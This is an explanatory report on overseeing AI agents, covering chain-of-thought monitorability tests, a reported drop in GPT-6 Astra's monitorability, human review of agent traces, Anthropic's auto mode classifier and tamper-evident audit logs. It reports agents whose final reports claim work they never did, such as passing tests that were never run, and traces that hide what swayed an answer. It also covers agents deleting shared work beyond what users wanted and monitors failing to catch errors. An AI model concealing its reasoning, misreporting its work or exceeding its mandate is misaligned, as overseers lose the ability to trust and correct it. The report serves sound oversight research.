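In an approximate keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves little room to explain how the model reached it. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final answer misses most acknowledgments of the hint.

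The hint test has weaknesses. A model may switch answers by chance, in which case a trace that doesn't attribute the switch to the hint is accurate. The questions come from exams, and the researchers know exactly what they planted, whereas the bank doesn't know in advance which detail of a file might sway its model. Even if a trace mentions the hint, everything else in it could still be invented. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses a variant in which the researchers insert a line of reasoning into the trace itself, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer, and check whether the model discloses it. The paper found that the inserted reasoning influences the output but models don't disclose this.

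### Visible, faithful and monitorable

A trace that fails the hint test can still be worth reading. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate three properties that people often run together. (They add a fourth, whether researchers can find the compact mechanism inside the model that produces a behaviour.)

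Reasoning is visible if someone can see it, and faithful if it reflects the computation behind the output. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor, whether a person or another AI model, can detect it from the trace or the output more accurately than a simple baseline could. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor, so a trace that lets a fraud specialist spot a problem may be useless to a trainee.

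Some companies show users a summary instead of the raw trace. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the hesitation and backtracking that a monitor would need. If the raw trace mentioned the applicant's final car payment only in passing, the summary might omit it.

Their first case study shows that monitoring can fail even when the monitors have ample information. A jury of three OpenAI language models judged whether another model's analysis of possible security flaws was correct. The jury was given the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. On 59 held-out tasks it matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across the three models it monitored, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a claim that hidden characters in text could make a program overrun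 its memory. The explanation was coherent, but the functions it described don't work that way. A human expert with the same materials agreed with the original human labels considerably better than the jury did, so the materials were not the main obstacle.

In the second case study, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether an expert's supposed opinion had changed a model's answer. But the monitor also had the correct answer, and anyone could have scored 22 just by checking whether the model had given the answer the expert supposedly favoured. The result shows that this behaviour is easy to detect, but not that the traces were faithful or even needed.

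### How an unfaithful trace can still help

Traces that explain individual decisions poorly can still expose a fault in the system if someone reads enough of them. Suppose the bank's model lets postcodes sway its recommendations, and its traces mention this 25% of the time, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the hint test. A reviewer with one affected file will probably see no mention of the postcode, but an analyst who reads the traces of 20 affected files has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.75²⁰). The calculation assumes that omissions are independent, so it fails if the model never mentions postcodes.

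Another argument is that traces are most informative on hard problems, where they matter most. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down and then add a justification. For a long enough problem, it needs the written steps to reach the answer, so the trace must contain some of the reasoning that produced it. Li and colleagues cite Scott Emmons and others, who distinguish these two uses of a trace and hold that monitorability, not faithfulness, matters for watching a system as it runs. The argument depends on how much a model can do without writing, which is changing.

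Some of the best recent measurements are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's newest flagship model. The tests extend the hint test to other kinds of behaviour. In some, the evaluators change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a patient's opinion to a health question, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In others the monitor has to tell which steps the model took, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is

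g-mean² = (share of real cases detected) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, a coin toss scores 0.25, and a monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72.

In these tests, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer traces generally made monitoring easier. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same advantage in two much smaller models. Traces therefore contain information that actions don't, although hint tests show that they also leave things out.

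### Monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the details for ordinary conditions, where nobody prompts the model to evade monitoring:

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
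| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline comes from shorter traces. Astra leaves the trace empty or nearly empty more often, and it can do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. At the same medium effort setting, it wrote much less than its predecessor and scored lower in almost every test. When the evaluators compared traces of similar length, much of the gap disappeared.

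In two tests, Astra's trace did not acknowledge what had influenced its answers. In one, a patient's opinion shifted the answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. In the models Young tested, the trace usually acknowledged the influence and the final answer left it out, so an overseer can't assume that either one always discloses more.

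The higher score for actions is partly good news, as in the patient-opinion test, but it is also partly misleading. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures as instructed, and Astra scored better because it hid them more clumsily. OpenAI does not claim that Astra was less inclined to hide them.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it misbehaves less often. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by its predecessor. But a drop in monitorability could also reduce the number of flags. This is less of a concern for conspicuous acts such as deleting someone's data, which a monitor can see without reading the reasoning trace, than for subtle ones such as deliberately doing poor work. In adversarial conditions, traces may fail to reveal what a model is doing.

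The cause of the decline is not settled. Astra uses a looped architecture, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces text, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the trace. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra's own traces than by the possibility that other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read the reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater ability to control what its traces contain, but that is a narrower point. In the two small looped models, extra loops lowered trace-only scores on logic, science and engineering questions under stress tests, while scores on five other tasks stayed fairly stable. The evidence so far doesn't show that looping makes traces unreadable, but those models have fewer than three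 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to Astra.

OpenAI adds that if later models decline by as much again, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. A bank that builds its review process around readable traces is therefore relying on a property its supplier may not be able to preserve.

### What agents report about their own work

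People overseeing an agent often read only the message it writes when it finishes, not the trace or the log. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these messages with what coding agents had done, using 5,851 sessions from developers working on their own projects, with 355,942 recorded actions. The agent writes its own plan and final report, but software around it records each action as it happens.

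They measured several kinds of divergence:

| Measure | Result | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that the final report refers to | 9.4% on average | 5,115 |
| Match between the real log and one reconstructed from the report | 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 5,289 |
| Planned steps that the agent never carried out | 27.7% on average | 2,646 |
| Reports that resemble the plan more than the actions | 38.7% | 2,327 |

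The first two figures sound worse than they are. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, such a report could refer to no more than 7% of the actions, however honest it was. Likewise, a reader who correctly inferred four of the 59 actions would score only 0.13 for the reconstruction. Both measures mostly reflect the brevity of summaries, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge is inevitable.

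An agent can also have good reason to abandon a planned step. If it opens a file and finds that the problem is somewhere else, it should change its plan. How far agents departed from their plans did not predict whether developers later had to correct their work.

The agent's report matters more after a change of plan. Suppose the bank's agent plans to read the credit file, read the bank statements and draft a letter. It skips the statements but reports all three steps. The report then matches all three planned steps in order, but only two of the three reported steps took place. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich subtract the second share from the first, which gives 0.33 here. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to the actions. The median across all sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more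 its report tended to resemble that plan (a correlation of 0.55).

Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the report shares with the log anything it shares with the plan, so the number cannot be positive. The definitions don't force the number to be positive when the agent strayed from the plan, but it usually was in the sessions with the greatest divergence. The comparison also sorts actions into only six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it measures whether the sequences look alike, not whether each statement in the report is true.

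The examples are better evidence than the rates of whether individual claims were true. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository when the log contained no such command. A third claimed to have opened a request for colleagues to review its code, but according to the log it had only inspected a run of the project's automated checks and read some files. The researchers also had a language model check claims against the logs, and it classified 35.3% as unsupported. They draw no conclusion from this figure because the model agreed poorly with human coders on a sample and was much more lenient towards the agents.

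All the sessions involved coding, and 83% came from a single product, Claude Code, so the rates may not carry over to an agent that handles loans. But in several of the false claims, the agent reported a result, such as passing tests, without taking the action needed to establish it, and a check for that would carry over. If the bank's agent reports that it has verified an applicant's debts, software can search the log for the step where it opened the bank statements, and warn the reviewer if there isn't one. This works only if the log is complete and unaltered, and the reviewer still has to judge whether the agent read the statements correctly.

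## Can people find errors in the traces of AI agents?

An action trace can be complete and accurate but too long for anyone to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 recordings of developers working with coding agents. The recordings averaged about 54,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In ordinary English, that would be about 40,000 words, or more than two and a half hours of reading.

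The steps also depend on one another. A reviewer who misjudges one of 60 separate loan applications can still judge the other 59 correctly, but an agent's sixtieth step may depend on its fourth. If each step has a 99% chance of being right when the earlier steps are right, the chance that all 60 are right is only 55% (0.99⁶⁰). If the agent gets a figure wrong at step 4 and uses it in the next 56 steps, those steps can also look consistent with one another.

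The reviewer is often the user who gave the agent the task to save time. If a proper check takes as long as doing the task herself, she has a strong incentive to check less.

### A family trip to the aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people verify the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults and children aged five and two, and plans four visits a year. The table breaks the task into six steps.

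| Step | What can go wrong | Where a reviewer could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the search | The plan ignores that prices depend on the date and on where the family lives | Not in the plan, unless she already knows how the aquarium sets its prices |
| Open a website | The agent uses an unofficial site | The screenshot of the page |
| Read the ticket prices | The agent leaves the box for Washington residents unticked | The same screenshot, if she notices an empty box |
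| Find the child's price | The agent can't find it and estimates one | A line of text in the trace |
| Calculate the saving | The agent makes an arithmetic mistake | The calculation, which she can repeat |
| Report the answer | The answer leaves out that one price was an estimate | Only by comparing the answer with the earlier line |

Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the older child's costs $28, the younger child gets in free, and passes for the family cost $300. (These prices are invented.) Four visits would cost two adults and their children $432, so the passes save $132. If the agent guesses $20 for the older child's ticket, it reports a saving of $100. If the family lives in Washington and should pay $32 per adult and $22 for the older child, the true saving is $44. All three answers look reasonable, and repeating the arithmetic would not reveal either error.

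In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology firm supervised this task and two others at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated the child's price. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

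Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway. In terms of the five links described earlier, some participants failed to look at the evidence, and others saw it but failed to correct the error.

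People did better on a simpler task, adding a pizza to an online order, where only one of nine attempts failed. In that attempt, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added by the agent, but the shopping basket held two.

The aquarium task also shows why errors in an agent's work can be hard to define. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. An answer that satisfied one of them would have been wrong for another.

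### Three ways to shorten a trace

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The Citation display was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The Specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and ticked each requirement the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family lives outside Washington.

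Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge three finished answers, two of which were wrong. The full trace remained available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6 min 30 s |
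| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8 min 45 s |

Participants did best with the Specification, but also took longest with it. However, each display had different questions, so the Flowchart's may have been harder. The gap between the best and worst displays was also only six judgements. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues present the study as exploratory.

When explaining why they accepted wrong answers, many participants wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one added that they could have followed a similar process. A flowchart with the steps "find ticket prices, find pass prices, compare" shows a reasonable way to answer the aquarium question, and it looks the same whether or not the agent guessed a price. Summarising the steps makes a trace quicker to read, but it does so by removing the details that contain the errors.

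### A display that raised confidence but caught no more errors

For the last study, the researchers built the Specification into the full trace. Readers could click on a requirement to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

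| | Standard display | New display | Standardised difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

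Accuracy rose by about four percentage points, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The averages that the researchers report for each type of answer imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the standard display and the same number with the new one. The improvement came from a drop in false alarms, from two to none.

The time saved is promising but uncertain, because its interval includes zero. Only the interval for confidence when people missed an error excludes zero, and it barely does. The study is too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but it gives no good evidence of one.

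The rise in confidence could make wrong approvals harder to catch. With the standard display, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident (3.64) than people who accepted a right one (5.05), so an organisation could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, confidence was 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so it no longer distinguished wrong approvals from right ones.

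The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the display by hand and followed the agent's own account. A requirement got a green tick if the agent claimed in the trace to have met it, even when it hadn't. A more accurate checklist might work better, but someone or something would have to check the agent's claims first. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere.

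A display of the agent's steps can't easily show what the agent failed to do. Several participants wondered whether better sources existed that the agent had never opened, and one said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

### Preventing errors and catching them

A reviewer can also influence an agent before it acts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely the person was involved.

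The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people faced problematic actions than whether they could correct the ones they could see. When people and agents worked from a plan, agents took fewer problematic actions, but people's success at intervening did not improve as much.

This still helps. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent attempts something harmful in 20% of tasks and its user stops 40% of those actions, so 12% of tasks end in harm. If planning cuts harmful actions to 10% of tasks, harm falls to 6% even though the user is no better at catching them. To get the same result through better reviewing alone, she would have to stop 70% of harmful actions. However, planning cannot help with problems that nobody foresees, and the user will catch those about as often as before.

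Participants' accounts suggest that whether they intervened depended not only on the controls they had, but also on whether a risky moment looked like it required judgement. An unticked box on a ticket page, for example, does not look like a decision. Chen and colleagues conclude that oversight should alert people to such moments in time, which more human involvement alone does not do.

### What developers check instead of the trace

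Software developers have more experience supervising agents than most people. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its finished work, but they rarely watched it run. Most never chose to look at its reasoning. The researchers suggest this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly.

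Developers found even finished work hard to review. They understood the agent's code less well than their own, and they had to review everything again after each correction in case the agent had changed something else. They used four shortcuts to complete the reviews.

The first was to treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent did. One developer said he looked at the plan, objected if he disliked something, and did not care what happened in between. Checking a plan is worthwhile, as the experiment on oversight strategies suggests, but it does not replace checking the work. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble that plan, so comparing the report with the plan may not reveal the change. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had to make sure that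 the agent did not invent or change its criteria as it worked. An agent can also follow a plan but get the details wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are quick to read and often catch mistakes, but they cover only what someone thought to test. Sun and colleagues made 500 changes that caused software to contradict its documentation without failing any existing test. One such change might make a scoring program accept similar answers instead of exact ones. They made these changes deliberately, so the number does not show how often agents make them. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured every requirement,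 but that people would then have to take full responsibility for the tests.

The third shortcut was to skim the agent's output, its reasons and its summary of changes for anything odd. A missing file is easier to spot this way than a wrong number, and agents' summaries leave out most of what the agents did.

Finally, developers tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents is a sensible check if they make different mistakes, but two agents that both read the outdated credit file would agree on the wrong debt figure.

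Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody could review everything. Their evidence is limited because 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and because interviews cannot show how many errors each shortcut lets through. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) reports a similar pattern among engineers observed at work, who concentrated most while planning and paid less attention as the agent produced more text. That study was even smaller, with four engineers according to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich.

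A larger survey suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully can still be careless about the actions they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who were not, perhaps because they used agents more. The answers are self-reported, and the sample is not representative of developers in general.

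### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone cannot show it, because most requests are probably safe. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and compare two invented users:

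| User | Dangerous requests rejected (of 100) | Safe requests rejected (of 9,900) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 90 | 210 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |

The two have the same approval rate, although one catches thirty times as many dangerous requests. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. They may read plans more closely than commands, which would fit what developers said in interviews. But plans may also need changing more often, and rejecting one before work starts wastes little effort.

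Testing how well people review requests requires knowing which ones are dangerous. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic therefore replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers did worse in longer sessions, a form of the approval fatigue discussed later.

This is much stronger evidence of poor review than the approval rate, but it has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how often they rejected safe commands, so we can't separate their sensitivity from their criterion. The company was also testing a product that it wanted to promote as an alternative to manual review.

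### Software that reviews actions first

That product is auto mode, in which a language model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Harmless actions such as reading a file skip the check. For the rest, a fast filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about what the filter blocked and releases most of it. If the model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

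In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People had caught six of the 116 it missed, so having both check every command would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

Real mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones. In another Anthropic test, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, such as by deleting shared work after a vague request to clean up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so it would seem more lenient than the users it replaced if judged by approval rate alone.

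Anthropic gives the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. It removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. When Anthropic restored both the explanations and the results, the reviewer did worse on the test of agents exceeding their instructions. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame its actions. The reviewer was a language model, so the result may not apply to people, but it is consistent with the experiments in which rationales made people less willing to object.

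Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and it acknowledged in the earlier post that auto mode may be worse for someone who already checks every action carefully.

### Picking out the decisions that need a person

Auto mode looks for dangerous actions, but an agent can also make a harmless-looking choice that its user would want to know about. For example, dropping incomplete records from an analysis doesn't damage the computer, but it may change the conclusion. Many users want to hear about such choices without approving every step. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users in which 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

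Sun and colleagues tested whether language models could find these choices. They took 100 real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent did, and cut each recording just before the objection. A model acting as a monitor had to name the decision that the user most needed to confirm and cite one or two pieces of evidence for it.

The researchers also built a tool that organises the recording before the monitor reads it. The tool splits the recording into small pieces, such as a command with its result, and groups them by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. It keeps links to the original text. For the bank's agent, one group might contain the request to verify the applicant's debts, the step where the agent opened the credit file and the agent's claim that it had verified the debts. The missing bank statements would be easier to notice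 there than in a list of 60 actions.

The table gives the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

| Monitor | Original recording | Organised recording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 60% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 37% |

All eight models tested did better with the organised recording, by about six points on average. Monitors also did worse on longer recordings. Across three of the models, the average score on the original recordings fell from 67% for the shortest third to 42% for the longest third. Organising the longest third raised that score by about 11 points.

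Citing the right evidence is also easier than understanding it. Two other language models scored how well each monitor described the decision, and no monitor averaged more than 0.52 out of 1. On the 500 hidden software changes, monitors with the tool scored between 0.16 and 0.73 for explaining what had changed.

The task was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the instructions told the monitor that every session contained a decision worth raising. The scores don't show how often it would alert users when nothing was wrong. The sessions also came from users who had objected, so they contain problems that people noticed without help. The hidden software changes are a better test of problems that people would miss.

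In five further cases, the researchers connected the tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while it worked on research tasks. In one case, the training data included samples derived from the validation data, which developers set aside to check a model, and this made the results look better than they were. With the tool, Codex found the problem, told the user and kept the original version. Without the tool, Codex did not disclose the key issue in any of the five cases. The cases are useful demonstrations, but five chosen cases cannot establish a success rate.

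None of these tests measured whether people make better decisions when a monitor chooses what they look at. Suppose the bank's reviewer has ten minutes for a trace of 60 actions, or ten seconds per action. If a monitor picks out three, she has more than three minutes for each. But if those three include the error 61% of the time, and she corrects 80% of the errors she examines, she stops 49% of all errors. Even if she corrected every error she examined, she would stop only 61% unless she also checked actions the monitor hadn't picked.

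## What can audit logs establish, and when?

A bank refuses a loan application in May, and the applicant complains in July. By then it is too late to stop the refusal letter, and the officer who approved it has handled more than two thousand other files. An investigator has to work out what happened from the audit log.

### One entry in the bank's log

This invented entry covers the step in which the agent sent the refusal.

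| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 May 2026, 10:42:15 |
| Requested by | M. Keller, loan officer |
| Carried out by | Loan agent 2.4, with the version of its language model |
| Permission | Grant 207: may send a decision letter for application 5512 after an officer approves it |
| Tool and details | Send letter; applicant's address; a code that identifies the exact text |
| Data used | Application form; credit file dated 14 January |
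| Result | Delivered at 10:42:17 |
| Approved by | M. Keller, who opened the file at 10:42:00 and approved at 10:42:11 |

The investigator can tell from this entry which letter went out, who asked for it, who approved it and which data the agent used. The credit file was almost four months old and the list does not include the bank statements, so she knows where to look for the error. But the entry doesn't contain the correct debt figure. It also doesn't show what the officer read in those eleven seconds, or whether she would have noticed the car loan if she had taken ten minutes. The investigator also can't tell whether the agent did anything that wasn't recorded.

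An auditor can learn less from an entry with fewer fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records an agent's call to a database but not the query or the data that came back. An auditor would know that the agent had looked something up, but little else. Draft standards allow entries like this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft's minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so a bank could meet that minimum without recording who received the letter.

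### How a hash chain reveals alterations

The entry is poor evidence if someone at the bank can edit it. Keller's manager, for example, might want the review to look longer than eleven seconds. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second text that has the same hash. Each stored hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

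h_i = H(r_i ‖ h_(i−1))

Here r_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the two pieces are joined.

You can check a toy hash chain by hand. Each entry is a time, written as a four-digit number. Its hash is the last three digits of the sum of 7 times that number and 3 times the previous hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Stored hash |
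|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent recommends refusal, 10:05 | 1005 | 7,035 + 0 = 7,035 | 035 |
| 2. Officer opens file, 10:42 | 1042 | 7,294 + 105 = 7,399 | 399 |
| 3. Officer approves refusal, 10:42 | 1042 | 7,294 + 1,197 = 8,491 | 491 |

Suppose the manager changes the time in entry 2 to 10:22, so that the review seems to have taken twenty minutes. The hash for that entry should now be 259, but the log still contains 399, and anyone who repeats the calculation will see the mismatch. If he replaces 399 with 259, the hash for entry 3 should become 071, but the log still contains 491. If he replaces 491 with 071 too, the log is consistent again. The bank can then catch him only if someone he can't influence kept a copy of the original final hash, 491. Auditors call such a copy a checkpoint.

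The toy function is easy to fool because many different times give the same three digits. A real one, such as SHA-256, produces a code of 256 binary digits, which rules this out in practice.

Nian and colleagues grade log protection on four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed. A digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. This protection adds little delay. Aegis, a tool that checks each agent action before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

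However, a hash chain preserves whatever went into the log, including errors. If the agent records that it verified the applicant's debts when it never opened the bank statements, the chain protects the false entry. If the agent sends a letter without recording it, there is no entry to check. A recorded letter gets a valid hash even if nobody authorised it. Kainan and Hershman add that signing a record does not stop someone from deleting it.

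Zhao cites a test of this in *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai and colleagues. The researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The first result follows from how a hash chain works. The second depends on the outside log capturing everything relevant, which a bank would have to arrange for every tool its agent can use.

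### Five properties of an auditable system

Nian and colleagues set out five properties a system needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on one of its actions. The examples in the last column apply them to the bank.

| Property | What the auditor has to establish | How the bank's log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | It records a database query but not the data returned |
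| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | It omits that a rule blocked an earlier letter and the agent tried again |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with policy | Officers may not approve letters they requested, but the log doesn't name the requester |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the agent that sent the letter but not the person or agent that assigned the task |
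| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | An administrator can edit it without leaving a trace |

A system can have four of these properties and lack the fifth, and the consequences are clearest when it lacks policy checkability. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone complied. The bank might have ten million entries and still not know whether officers were approving their own requests. The correct verdict would be "undecidable" rather than compliance or violation, and nobody could add the missing field two months later.

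Nian and colleagues reviewed published designs and found none that covered all five properties. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected. The review doesn't show what companies have built privately, and its evidence about real software is indirect. An automated scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, and Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to meet the stricter requirements of an audit.

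Investigators can sometimes recover part of a missing log. One method embeds a hidden statistical signal in the text that each agent writes, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which passage. It correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text in tests with four to six agents, but only about 22% to 24% in a harder test with all agent identifiers removed. The method can't show whether an action complied with policy.

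### When no record can support a claim

Banks make claims about all their decisions, such as "an officer approves every refusal letter". Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until the bank has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to test the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. An auditor must also be able to obtain those records.

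Zhao then proves, under a simplified model, that no record can support a claim of this kind unless three conditions hold:

- Coverage: there is evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. One way to get it is from a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the log of a mail gateway that every letter must pass through.
- Authorisation: an independent record shows that a person approved the action, including the details that the policy covers, such as the recipient.
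- Completeness: the auditor has established separately that nothing is missing, because signatures and hash chains can't establish it.

The proof compares two possible histories. Suppose the agent's log for May contains 40 refusal letters, all with approvals. In one history, those are all the letters it sent. In the other, it also sent an unapproved letter and left it out of the log. Because the log is identical in both cases, an auditor who reads only the log would be wrong to answer "supported" in the second history and wrong to answer "contradicted" in the first, so the only safe answer is "undecidable". Signing the log makes no difference, because the agent would sign the same 40 entries either way.

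A bank's logs can refute its assurances much more easily than they can confirm them. One letter without an approval is enough to contradict the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete.

Zhao illustrates this with a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make the claim checkable, the firm narrows it to emails sent in March with attachments. Its policy requires an approved permission that names the recipient and the attachment and is stored on a separate server.

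| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't record what the agent sent |
| The agent's log, the permission server and the mail gateway all agree about an email | That email complied |
| A user confirmed an email in the agent's chat window, but the complete permission log has no approval | Violation, which contradicts the claim for the whole month |
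| The permission log for the hour in question is lost | Undecidable for that email |
| The agent's signed log contains three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth, since a person may have used the same account |

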